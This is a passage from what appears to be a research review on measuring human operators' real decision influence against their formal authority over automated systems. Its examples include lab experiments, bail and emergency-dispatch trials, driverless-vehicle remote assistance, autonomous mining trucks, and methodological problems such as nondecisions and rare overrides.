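The averages generally followed the predictions, with a correlation of 0.98 across the six conditions. But when participants with poor classification ability worked with a good system with the same threshold, they contributed far more than the 12% they should have according to the model, scoring 46% in the first experiment and 43% in the second. They overestimated their own ability and gave the system's signals too little weight. In both experiments they would have classified items more accurately by ignoring the rectangles and always following the signal. Predicted and measured scores can therefore differ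 widely even when their correlation is close to 1, and a higher score can mean worse decisions.

The "felt responsibility" column shows perceived influence, averaged from three questions about how much participants had used the system, relied on it and benefited from it. Answers were reversed where necessary so that a high number meant a large human contribution. These ratings also correlated strongly with the measured scores (0.94 across the six averages). Douer and Meyer concluded that participants judged their contribution quite accurately.

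That conclusion is too strong, because the ratings show only that people noticed when they were contributing more or less. No one can say whether a rating of 4.3 out of 7 correctly corresponds to a measured score of 77%. In the second experiment, the average ratings and average measured scores matched exactly after rescaling, but with only two conditions, standardising both sets would guarantee a match whenever they moved in the same direction. Participants' ratings also seemed to depend more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had contributed.

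Averages also hide differences between individuals. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was only 0.43. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of partially automated driving, did not confirm the expected relationship between how responsible drivers felt and how often they took over. Its exploratory results suggest that drivers may notice large or late interventions more than subtle ones. A rating of felt responsibility is therefore a poor substitute for a record of each operator's decisions.

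### Judging someone else's contribution

Managers usually judge an operator's contribution from the outside. To study such judgments, Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, repeated the inspection task with 30 pairs of students. One member of each pair, the actor, classified the items. The other, the observer, sat behind the actor and could see the rectangles, signals, choices and results. The two could not talk and completed their questionnaires separately. All the actors had poor classification ability.

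| | Poor system | Good system |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted score | 69% | 12% |
| Actors' measured score | 81% | 49% |
| Actors' rating of their own contribution (1–7) | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Observers' rating of the actors' contribution (1–7) | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Both groups realised that the actors contributed less with the good system, but the actors' ratings fell by 2.0 points and the observers' by only 1.1. When asked directly, actors said they had relied much more on the good system, while observers thought the actors had relied on it only slightly more. The actors were also biased, since they rated the poor system as worse than themselves even though it was equally able. Colleagues' ratings of an operator's influence can correct for self-flattery, but these results suggest they may understate how much that influence changes when the software improves.

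In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) found a wider disagreement at a cheese factory in Israel. When a sensor indicates that one of 30 milk containers is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. A faulty sensor sends a false alert about once a month. Flushing a container that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, while going to check an empty one delays production and costs 750 shekels.

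The alerts are so reliable that checking them is rarely worth the cost. The operators estimated that about 90% of the time they could tell by themselves whether a container was empty. On that basis, even when an operator doubts an alert, there is a 99.775% chance that it is right. The expected cost of checking is then about 748 shekels, compared with 11 for flushing. A rational operator always obeys the alert, so the predicted ResQu score is 0.

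The researchers then described an operator who obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. An operator at the factory thought this person had acted mostly correctly and had little responsibility. The shift supervisor held the person fully responsible, and the quality assurance manager and the chief financial officer gave similar scores. Only five people took part, and the researchers call the responses anecdotal. They also did not measure real operators' decisions, so the 0 describes an ideal operator at that factory.

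The managers also had a better argument than one would think from the score. In the scenario, the shift supervisor had filled that container half an hour earlier, and a container usually lasts four hours. The supervisor complained that the operator could have called to ask. That call might well have exposed the false alert, but the calculation included only the average reliability of an operator's own memory, not what the supervisor knew. So even if obeying the alert is the best general policy, it may be a mistake in a case like this one.

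An average score cannot be used to settle a dispute about one event, because a single event has no distribution from which to calculate entropy. Douer and Meyer's 2023 paper therefore proposes two other measures for past decisions in which the human chose the action. One estimates how much the person's information should have changed their beliefs, compared with the system's. It ranges from 0, if the person's information added nothing, to 1, if the system's added nothing.

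The other measure estimates how reasonable the action was. It divides *e* raised to the expected value of the chosen action by *e* raised to the expected value of the best one, so the best action scores 1. As written, the formula gives different scores depending on the units of value. For the doubtful cheese-factory operator, going to check scores almost 0 if costs are in shekels, but 0.48 if they are in thousands of shekels. An investigator would have to justify the choice of units before using the score to judge anyone.

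### Recording a judgement before the advice

A log of final decisions does not show whether an operator agreed with the software's recommendation or just followed it. The most direct solution is to ask for the operator's judgement before showing the recommendation.

Suppose two controllers both produce the table of 1,000 alerts shown earlier, so each has an override rate of 2.8% and a score of 0.23. Before seeing each recommendation, they record whether they would stop the truck. Each controller agrees with the software on 180 stops. The first had already chosen to stop in 170 of those cases and the second in only 30, so the software changed 10 of the first controller's decisions and 150 of the second's.

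*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a fuller version of this procedure. Participants made a yes-or-no prediction about a person and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw an AI system's prediction and explanation, and had to identify the features it highlighted to prove they had read it. They then made a second prediction and rated their confidence again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers cannot infer reliance from a person's choices when the first answer already matches the advice. In such cases, a rise in confidence would at least show that the advice had some effect.

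In live operations, the main drawback of recording a first judgement is the time it takes. At ten seconds each, 1,000 alerts require almost three extra hours of work, and a controller with two seconds to stop a truck cannot do it at all. The procedure may also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. A controller who has to form an opinion first may think more independently than usual, or may be reluctant to abandon a recorded answer. Asking for a first judgement on a random sample of less urgent alerts would reduce the extra work, but the results would apply only to that kind of alert.

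### Withholding advice at random

Researchers can avoid asking for two judgements by randomly showing or hiding the recommendation in each case. Random selection should make the cases with and without visible advice otherwise similar, so the difference in operators' decisions between them is an estimate of the advice's effect.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a person's first court appearance after arrest, a judge decides whether to require cash bail or release the person without a deposit. A formula recommended one or the other, based on risk scores calculated from the person's age and criminal history. The judge saw the recommendation only in randomly selected cases, but the researchers knew it for every case. Applying the ResQu formula to the paper's counts gives the last row of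 this table.

| | Recommendation shown | Recommendation withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 948 | 943 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 75.5% | 69.9% |
| Judge's decision differed from it | 24.5% | 30.1% |
| ResQu score | 0.83 | 0.91 |

Showing the judge the recommendation increased agreement with it by only 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). Most of the agreement was therefore not influence, since the judge would have made the same decision anyway. The 5.6 points are a net figure, so the number of changed decisions would be higher if the recommendation also pushed the judge the other way in some cases. The small effect is consistent with a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) in *Man and Machine*, which concluded that such tools have so far changed judges' bail and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all.

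The last column also shows a weakness of the ResQu score. A recommendation that the judge never saw cannot have influenced the decision, so a true measure of the judge's independence would be 1. But the judge and the formula tended to agree, presumably because they considered some of the same facts, and ResQu counts that agreement as the machine's contribution, which lowers the score to 0.91.

In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) withheld advice in Copenhagen's emergency call centre, where seconds count and doing so is harder to justify. Software listened to calls, and when it suspected a cardiac arrest, chance determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. Among confirmed arrests, dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it. The difference was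 not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 7 percentage points. The override rate would not have shown that the alert may have had little influence, because dispatchers "followed" it in 93% of these cases but would apparently have recognised most of the arrests without it.

Collecting such evidence can be slow and ethically difficult. The trial ran for 16 months, and technical downtime meant that the software processed only three-quarters of the calls. The researchers randomised 5,242 calls but later excluded 4,588, mostly because the alert was false, so the main comparison doesn't measure how false alerts affected dispatchers. They also hid a correct alert in 336 real cardiac arrests, and dispatchers missed 32 of those. Nobody knew beforehand that the alerts would help, which is the usual ethical justification for a trial,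 and obeying every alert would have sent out many unnecessary ambulances. Even so, a mining company would struggle to justify hiding a warning about a person on the road.

A mine could keep safety alerts and automatic braking on and withhold only route or speed recommendations. It could also test the safety alerts in a simulator, though without the pressure of real work. In either case, the controllers would need to know that a blank screen no longer means the software has nothing to recommend. They may then watch more carefully than usual, which would make the software look less influential than it normally is. Controllers can also learn from the recommendations they see and apply what they learned when one is withheld. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) offers advice for experiments in which people encounter the same algorithm repeatedly.

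A researcher can hide the advice to measure how much the machine influences the person, or vary the person to measure how much difference a particular person makes. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, suggests randomly assigning advisers to students to help separate the effects of human discretion from those of the algorithm. The mine could randomly assign controllers to shifts and compare how often each one stops trucks after the same recommendations. It would not have to hide any warnings and would need to change little more than the roster, although a record of who proposed and corrected each decision would help explain any differences. This method detects only influence that varies between controllers. If all of them would overrule the software on a wet ramp, their stop rates would be the same and the comparison would miss their influence.

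## Where have operators' influence and formal authority been found to differ, and why?

Researchers rarely measure both operators' formal authority and their actual influence over the same decisions, so most of the evidence for a gap is indirect. Experimenters usually vary how much control people have and record how they feel or perform. Accident investigators describe real work but cover few decisions, and companies choose what to disclose. Five reasons for operators having less influence than their formal roles suggest come up repeatedly: options filtered in advance, dependence on the system's information, too little time, heavy workload and penalties for intervening. Some operators, however, have more influence than their role descriptions give them.

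### Options filtered in advance

An operator can make the final choice and still have little influence, because software has already removed most of the alternatives. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue on conceptual grounds that effective oversight requires causal power, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. In their account, a person lacks causal power if they have only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work, which seem to influence the system but make no relevant difference.

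In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied narrowed choices in an experiment where 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone got into a critical situation, such as bad weather. A sound signalled that the participant had to take over. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants then had up to seven seconds to select one or reject them all.

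One group could select any of the six actions. For the other three groups, a simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one, depending on the group. The system never removed the correct action in the first nine situations. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so every participant experienced at least one crash. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

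Participants with only one selectable action felt less responsible than those in any other group. They also felt they had known less and had done less to cause the crash. They chose correctly more often and decided faster. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly in felt responsibility, accuracy or speed. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups. According to the abstract, neither did ratings of the AI system's responsibility, but the results section includes a significant difference between the one-option and six-option groups.

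Participants rarely rejected every action. Out of 700 decisions at each number of options, they did so 22 times with one option, 11 with two, 6 with four and 11 with six. These add up to 50, although the paper's discussion gives 44. Either figure is less than 2% of the 2,800 decisions. That total matches the 280 people the researchers recruited, not the 274 they analysed.

The experiment measured felt responsibility, accuracy and speed, but not decision influence. Its design still shows how much influence participants had in two cases. Those with one option could only accept or reject it, and rejecting it could not resolve the situation. In the final situation, nobody could prevent the crash, however many options they had. People with two or more options still felt more responsible, which suggests that the feeling came from having a choice rather than from affecting the outcome. However,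 the one-option group probably saw few crashes besides the unavoidable one, while the others also caused some by choosing badly. The statement about "the crash" didn't specify which one, so they may have had those other crashes in mind.

A researcher could estimate the filter's influence by checking how often the six-option group chose actions that were unavailable to the other groups. If it almost never did, the filter changed very few decisions.

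Remote assistants for driverless taxis also choose from what a system presents to them. They work in operations centres and help when the driving software meets something it cannot interpret. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what these workers may do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its software acts on a suggestion only if it can do so safely. The replies from five companies that carry passengers describe these rights:

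| Company | What remote staff may do | What the vehicle may do with their input | Whether staff can move the vehicle directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices, or approve ones the vehicle proposes | Reject, adjust or delay it | No |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan, suggest another path or, in limited circumstances, direct it to stop | Decline to carry it out if it is unsafe | No |
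| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | Determine whether and how to follow it | No |
| Waymo | Answer questions or suggest a path | Reject it | Only by prompting a stopped vehicle forward at 2 mph, which staff had never done outside training |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path or issue commands such as a short nudge | Restrict some functions, depending on the situation | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort |

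These statements of formal authority come from the companies themselves, which have an interest in presenting their vehicles as autonomous. According to Waymo's letter, its assistants do not watch vehicles for signs of trouble, because the vehicle contacts them when it needs help. The software therefore determines which decisions reach a person. If it misreads a scene without registering any uncertainty, it sends no request and the assistant has no decision to make.

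Markey also asked how often vehicles request help and in what proportion of sessions the human's input alters the driving plan. That proportion would have been a fairly direct measure of decision influence, but none of the companies supplied it. Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven also refused to disclose how often staff intervene. Motional did disclose that unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. This shows a change in the kinds of problems that reach assistants, but not how often an assistant's answer changed what the vehicle did.

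### Dependence on the system's information

An incident in Austin, Texas, shows how much can depend on one answer from a remote assistant. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reports that on 12 January 2026 an unoccupied Waymo vehicle stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The vehicle sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it, and there was no crash.

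The agent could see only what the vehicle transmitted. The NTSB has not yet established why the answer was wrong. The image may have been poor or out of date, or the agent may have misread a clear one. Markey's staff asked whether the agent held a US driver's licence, since about half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and need only a local one. The agent was in Michigan, so the lack of a US licence is a less likely explanation.

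The companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this. The doubt is justified when a vehicle requests advice because its software has not resolved a question, as happened with the bus. A vehicle can reject a path that its sensors show to be blocked, but it has less basis for rejecting a wrong answer to a question it could not resolve. One incident cannot show how often this happens.

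At mines, the control system's map can differ from what is marked on the ground. Much of the evidence comes from Australia, which had 706 of the world's 1,070 autonomous haul trucks in 2022, according to *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024). WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a night-shift collision that appears to be the one at Jimblebar. A control room operator directed an autonomous truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but no signs or markings on the ground warned drivers of manned vehicles. The truck collided with an oncoming water cart, whose driver did not know the truck's assigned path.

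The control room operator had decision influence, since the truck turned where the operator had directed it. But if the operator knew only what the control system contained, the turn would have looked like any other, and the operator could not have known that the water cart's driver had no warning of it.

People near the trucks also depend on the communications network. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes how two autonomous trucks stopped, as the protocol required, after a communications trailer failed. The mine sent two operators to recover them manually. As the operators tried to board, both trucks unexpectedly drove forward. Their task was to take over the trucks, but at that moment they could not control whether the trucks moved.

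### Too little time

A remote assistant's answer has no influence if the vehicle has already acted. Waymo states in its letter that its software resolves "a vast majority" of requests before an assistant answers. It gives no figure, but if this is right, counting requests would greatly overstate the assistants' influence. A researcher would need to count only the sessions in which the answer arrived in time, and then determine how many of those answers changed the vehicle's plan.

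Waymo does not intend its remote agents to prevent collisions. In Santa Monica, California, one of its vehicles was travelling at 17 mph when it braked and struck a student, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, which is investigating, a remote agent then called the emergency services and later gave the vehicle directions to the kerb. The agent helped to determine where the vehicle waited for the police, but the NTSB does not describe the agent playing any part in the braking. Giving the agent little influence over braking may be sensible, as with a haul truck that brakes faster than a controller can react. This design would be misleading only if Waymo presented the agent as a safeguard against such collisions.

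Much of the public argument about timing concerns latency, the delay in sending information between the vehicle and the assistant. Waymo's *Advice, not control* gives a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. But the company's average for a whole request, including the assistant's review and response, is "a matter of seconds". The difference between centres is therefore a small part of the delay, and cutting it would help little when an assistant needs several seconds to understand a junction.

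### Heavy workload

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) is the company's own account of a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when many of its vehicles needed help at once. The vehicles treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person for confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and the spike in requests created a backlog. Some responses came late enough to add to the congestion.

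The assistants' formal role was the same as on any other day. Waymo has about 70 on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles. Suppose that all 70 could help and that each request took 20 seconds. They would clear 210 requests a minute. If 300 a minute arrived for ten minutes, 900 would be waiting at the end, and the last of them would wait more than four minutes. (Only the staffing and fleet figures are Waymo's.)

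Waymo responded by giving its vehicles more information about power cuts so that they could proceed "more decisively". This should reduce the backlog because the vehicles would send fewer of these decisions to people. The assistants would then have even less influence over how vehicles handle dark signals, while keeping the same formal authority over the requests that still reach them.

Experiments do not support using workload as a proxy for influence. In *The Impact of Role Authority and Communication Initiative on HAT Outcomes*, Guyton, Pierson and colleagues (2022) had people search a field environment with Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot. They varied whether the robot was the person's peer or subordinate, and whether it communicated proactively or only reactively. They examined performance, trust, workload and team cohesion, and found that workload was higher when the robot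 was the subordinate.

That experiment varied formal authority and measured some of its effects, but not how much the person or the robot changed the team's decisions. More authority may have meant more work, because a subordinate needs directing. If so, extra authority could leave a person with less time to use it. Testing this would require a record of which search decisions changed because of the person.

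*Examining the Impact of Varying Levels of AI Teammate Influence* describes a mixed-methods experiment that instead varied the machine's influence, by changing how much AI teammates affected resources the whole team shared. People's performance could stop improving when the AI's influence grew over time, while reducing that influence could encourage them to improve. Highly influential AI teammates also made people perceive a heavier workload. Participants' acceptance depended more on whether the AI used its influence to help with their personal goals than on how much influence it had.

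In this experiment, the researchers set the level of influence and measured its effects on people. A large effect by the AI on the shared resources would not prove that it had taken decisions away from anyone, because the AI and the people could both affect those resources. Across the two experiments, a heavy workload could accompany either more human authority or more machine influence.

Field research points to similar demands at mines. Luleå University of Technology (2026) reports on a thesis by Erik Lund that included a case study of an autonomous transport system in a Swedish mine. Automation did not replace the operators, but it made their work less manual. Lund argues that a shift towards monitoring and coordination places new demands on attention, judgement and collaboration. This evidence describes the content of the work but doesn't show how often the operators' judgement changed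 what the vehicles did.

### Penalties for intervening

The evidence is weakest on the effect of penalties. Woods's double-bind depends on fear of blame, but none of the experiments above varied the penalty. Operators in the cheese-factory study faced the opposite kind of blame, since managers held a hypothetical operator responsible for obeying a false alert.

Waymo's letter describes some of the pressures on remote assistants. The company measures their correctness and handling time. An assistant who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and must complete remedial training before returning to live work. May Mobility can dismiss assistants for repeated or severe errors, while Tesla temporarily removes an assistant from duty for coaching. Aurora prohibits retaliation against employees who report safety concerns.

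These rules penalise errors rather than intervention itself, so their effect on influence depends on which errors the company notices. If auditors reviewed every vehicle that passed a school bus but few that waited too long at an empty junction, an assistant would have a reason to answer cautiously even when fairly sure that the way was clear. A researcher could test for this by comparing each assistant's answers to similar requests before and after a decertification. The companies keep logs that might allow this comparison, but they have not published them.

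Penalties also feature in the Human Authority Index, which Chirgwin (2026), in *Human Authority in the Age of Intelligent Systems*, proposes for industries such as mining. It is a conceptual framework and has not been validated. It combines three ratings into one score:

- **Decision clarity:** whether people understand their role, the system's behaviour and when they may override or escalate.
- **Cognitive sustainability:** whether operators can meet the demands on their attention over time and keep their skills.
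- **Psychosocial safety:** whether they feel that they have control, find the work meaningful and can report errors without fear of blame.

Chirgwin illustrates the index with an invented remote operations centre for autonomous haul trucks, before and after a redesign. Before it, operators manage more than 20 trucks, receive many false alarms and worry about being scrutinised when they intervene. After it, the interface displays the reason for each automated action, and the company promises not to blame operators for decisions made in good faith. Near-miss reports then rise by 34%, but this figure is also invented, so it is not evidence that such a redesign works.

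The index rates the conditions under which operators might have influence, along with some perceived influence, but it does not measure decision influence. A weighted average could also hide a low score on a condition that makes the others useless. If a controller scores 9 out of 10 for clarity and for psychosocial safety but 1 for cognitive sustainability, the unweighted average is 6.3, even though a controller too overloaded to read an alert cannot act on it, however clear the procedure is.

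### Influence beyond written authority

The sociologist David Mechanic's 1962 article *Sources of Power of Lower Participants in Complex Organizations* is the classic account of the opposite gap, in which influence exceeds formal authority. Mechanic defined power as any force that produces behaviour that would not otherwise have occurred, which is close to decision influence. He argued that people low in a hierarchy gain power when their superiors depend on them for access to information, other people or equipment. His argument is conceptual and draws on earlier field studies.

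One of Mechanic's examples came from Thomas Scheff's research in a mental hospital. Doctors stayed on a ward only briefly and had more administrative work than they wanted. The ward attendants took on some of that work and in return gained a say in decisions about patients. If a doctor broke the bargain, the attendants could withhold information or stop cooperating. The doctors kept their formal authority but found it hard to use without the attendants' help.

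In a field study of French state tobacco factories, published in 1964, Michel Crozier found that maintenance workers had more influence than formal authority. Machine breakdowns were among the few events that management could not plan for, and only the maintenance workers knew how to repair them. They protected this advantage by teaching repairs by word of mouth instead of writing them down. Supervisors who outranked them therefore had little control over when production resumed.

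At the invented mine, the controllers gain such influence from their knowledge of the wet ramps and from the "under inspection" workaround. The grader driver gains it by deciding when to report damage. Automation can remove this influence as well as create it. If a new sensor sent road conditions straight to the superintendent, the controllers' suggestions might have much less effect, even though their role description had not changed.

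Operators can have extra influence without extra expertise, as the overconfident participants in the ResQu experiments showed. The remote agent in Austin, who gave a wrong answer, also seems to have had more influence than the formal role suggests. Waymo says the agent only supplied information and the software decided whether to use it, but a single "No" apparently led a stationary vehicle to drive past the bus. The agent's influence is probable but not certain, because the software often resolves its own requests and the vehicle might eventually have moved without an answer.

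In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman argues on conceptual grounds that remote assistance can amount to driving, because one additional input can be enough to make someone a driver, even without an accelerator. Koopman suggests that a vehicle waiting for remote assistance could count as temporarily operating at a lower level of automation, at which a person must supervise it. Waymo would reply that its software remains in charge of steering, braking and the decision to proceed. Koopman's position ties formal authority to what the human input does, while Waymo's ties it to which party executes the manoeuvre. Neither position is evidence of how often the input changes what happens.

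### The moral crumple zone

When a system fails, an operator with little influence may still take most of the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the moral and legal responsibility, which protects the system and its makers. Elish based the argument on case studies including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

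The idea is that the operator had limited control and received a disproportionate share of the blame. Researchers can check these two claims separately. The 2018 Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg is a useful test because the NTSB completed its investigation and the courts resolved the case against the operator.

The evidence on how much control the operator had is mixed. The car's alert came too late to help. The NTSB's final report in 2019 found that the software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. However, the investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator, who had been looking at a phone, therefore had some practical ability to act, although hours of watching a car that usually drives itself make inattention more likely.

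The investigators and the courts assigned blame differently. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's risk assessment, supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Elish's account fits the criminal outcome fairly well, but not the investigation, which spread responsibility more widely. Her account also understates what this operator could have done, unless the design of the job is counted as a partial cause of the distraction.

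The Austin incident was also quickly blamed on human error. Two days after the NTSB's preliminary account appeared, the trade outlet School Bus Fleet published *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), although the NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause. The NTSB had reported the agent's wrong answer, but it was also investigating other occasions on which Waymo vehicles passed stopped school buses in Austin. Federal regulators had opened an inquiry into the problem in October 2025, and Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update in December, a month before the agent's mistake. If vehicles passed some of those buses without contacting an agent, a more careful agent could not have stopped them.

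## What validity problems do the methods share, and how can a study reduce them?

If a driverless taxi passes a school bus without asking a remote agent for help, the log of the agents' answers has no entry for it. A survey of the agents would miss it too, because they never knew about it. Problems like this affect most methods of measuring operators' influence. Researchers can usually reduce them by collecting evidence about what the records leave out or by combining methods that tend to go wrong for different reasons.

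### Decisions that never reach the agenda

In his 1961 study of who governed New Haven, Connecticut, the political scientist Robert Dahl roughly measured a person's influence by how often they successfully initiated an important policy or vetoed someone else's. Counting operators' adopted proposals and overrides follows the same logic.

Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, objected that this test covers only people who openly take part in decisions. People can also use power by upholding values and rules of procedure that keep an issue from coming up. When they fully succeed, there is no decision on the issue for a researcher to find. Bachrach and Baratz called this practice "nondecision-making" in *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963).

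At the invented mine, the record contains five rejected proposals about stopping rights, a topic the project sponsor had ruled out in advance. If the controllers had read the project's scope and kept quiet, the record would have contained no such proposals, and they would have appeared satisfied with the rights they had.

Debnam (1975) argued in *Nondecisions and Power* that the concept of nondecisions was confused, because it did not separate covert control from a more general bias in how a community works, and that ordinary analysis of decisions could do the same job. This is persuasive in the sponsor's case, because setting the scope was itself a decision and the sponsor probably left an email about it. It is less persuasive when nobody decided anything, as would be the case if neither the controllers nor their managers had ever thought of the number of trucks per controller as something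 to discuss. Bachrach and Baratz allowed for this possibility, since people can dominate unknowingly if nobody has seriously challenged them.

A researcher can look for deliberate exclusions by collecting project briefs and early drafts of meeting agendas, then asking who removed each item. Issues that nobody has considered are harder to find, but the researcher can look for them by comparing the mine with another where controllers do help to set the number of trucks. The comparison can't prove that the local controllers want the same say, but it gives the researcher a reason to ask. Most of this evidence concerns design influence, because agendas usually cover rules and equipment more than individual stops.

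Bachrach and Baratz also defined power, influence and authority in unusual ways. For them, power depends on a threat of sanctions, influence changes someone's course of action without such a threat, and authority exists when people comply because a command seems reasonable to them. By this definition, a police officer's badge does not confer authority, although it would be good evidence of formal authority. Decision influence covers all three cases because it concerns whether the decision changed, whatever the other person's reason for complying.

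### Suggestions that operators keep to themselves

Operators may also keep an issue off the agenda themselves because they expect managers to overrule them. Bachrach and Baratz discuss this as the "rule of anticipated reactions", a phrase from the political theorist Carl Friedrich. A US president who sends Congress only bills that it is likely to accept will see most of them pass, but that record is not evidence of power over Congress.

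The same rule makes the controller's informal influence over routes harder to measure. The superintendent adopts almost all of the controller's suggestions, but this can overstate the controller's decision influence if the controller holds back suggestions that would probably be rejected. Suppose that in one month the controller wants 40 route changes, suggests only the 20 that the superintendent will probably like, and gets 19 of them. The acceptance rate is 95%, but the controller got only 48% of the changes they wanted.

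An operator's influence can also go unseen when others anticipate the operator's objections. A citizens' commission in New Haven did not veto the mayor's proposals, and Dahl took this as evidence that the commission had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz replied that it might have been so powerful that the mayor avoided proposing anything it would oppose. The mine's engineers might likewise never suggest removing the stop command because they know the controllers would object.

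Repeated rejection seems to make people less willing to speak up. *Voice in the Void* (Andrieu, Milhabet and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 339 students and 315 US retail workers. The researchers asked participants for suggestions on four topics, such as aspects of student life or working conditions. After each topic, they told some participants that they had rejected their ideas, told others that they had accepted them, and gave the rest no verdict, with participants assigned to these groups at random. They then offered everyone an optional fifth topic. In both experiments, participants whose ideas had been rejected every time were less likely to accept the offer and felt more helpless.

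The student experiment also shows how rejection can bias a sample. The final analysis included 133 of the 404 students who started in the accepted group (33%), but only 86 of the 420 in the rejected group (20%), partly because more of the rejected students dropped out. If controllers whose ideas have failed decline to join a study, it will overestimate controllers' influence. Paying participants may help to keep them in the study, but it can hide how resigned they feel. The retail workers, who were paid to take part, did not make fewer suggestions as the rejections accumulated. The difference appeared only in their response to the optional topic and in how helpless they said they felt.

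Silence may be less common when the danger is immediate. In *Silence that may kill* (2012), 1,751 aircrew reported staying silent in half of the situations where they could have spoken up, mainly because of operational pressures and fear of punishment or damaged relationships. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) examined transcripts of cockpit recordings from 172 accidents and found that crew members spoke up in all but two.

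These results are compatible, because a crew that raised one concern and suppressed three others would count as having spoken up, and people facing death have unusually strong reasons to speak. The recordings also come only from accidents, so they cannot show how often a warning prevents one. They do show that speaking up is different from having influence, because the accidents still happened. At the mine, a controller might shout about a person on the road but say nothing for years about a badly chosen alert threshold. Researchers should therefore measure silence separately for each type of decision. For example, they could ask controllers on a random sample of shifts to note privately any change they considered but did not mention.

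### When the study or the software changes the team

People often work more carefully when someone is watching. In a 2014 hospital study, Jocelyn Srigley and colleagues put electronic counters on hand-hygiene dispensers and found that staff used the dispensers about three times as often within sight of an auditor. A controller sitting beside an observer may likewise open every alert. Researchers can check for this in the mine's log. If the controller opens 90% of alerts on observed shifts and 60% on others, the observer saw unusually careful work. Controllers may also behave differently because they know researchers will read the log, so records from before the study was announced are especially useful.

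Telling people about the findings can also change the team. Read points out in *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics* (Salmon, Read and colleagues, 2020) that a senior manager who reviews a model of their organisation may start making decisions differently, which puts the model out of date. A superintendent who learns halfway through a study that controllers influence many of the routes might start asking for their advice, or stop taking it. It is better to withhold interim results, except those that reveal an immediate danger.

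Software updates are harder to avoid in a study that lasts for months. Suppose the controllers override 4% of recommendations before an update and 1% afterwards. The software may have improved, or a new screen may have made overriding more awkward. The researcher could run the old version on the new data without showing anyone its output. If the two versions make nearly all the same recommendations, better advice can't explain the fall. The researcher should also report results for each version separately. If the mine updates one pit before the others, the researcher can use the unchanged pits to check whether weather or production pressure had a similar effect.

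### An override once in 10,000 decisions

The decisions in which an operator matters most may be too rare to appear in a study. A warranted override is one that the operator ought to make because the software is wrong. Suppose the need for one arises once in every 10,000 decisions on average, and each decision is independent of the others. The probability that a log of 3,000 decisions contains no such case is

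(1 − 1/10,000)^3,000^ ≈ 0.74

The log therefore has about a 74% chance of containing no errors. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the researcher would need about 30,000 decisions. A log without errors is also weak evidence that the software is safe. Even if the software were wrong in one in every 1,000 decisions, a log of 3,000 decisions would contain no errors about 5% of the time.

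Such cases tend to cluster, which raises the chance of missing them all. If each bad storm produces five of them, such storms occur once in 50,000 decisions, and that chance rises to about 94%.

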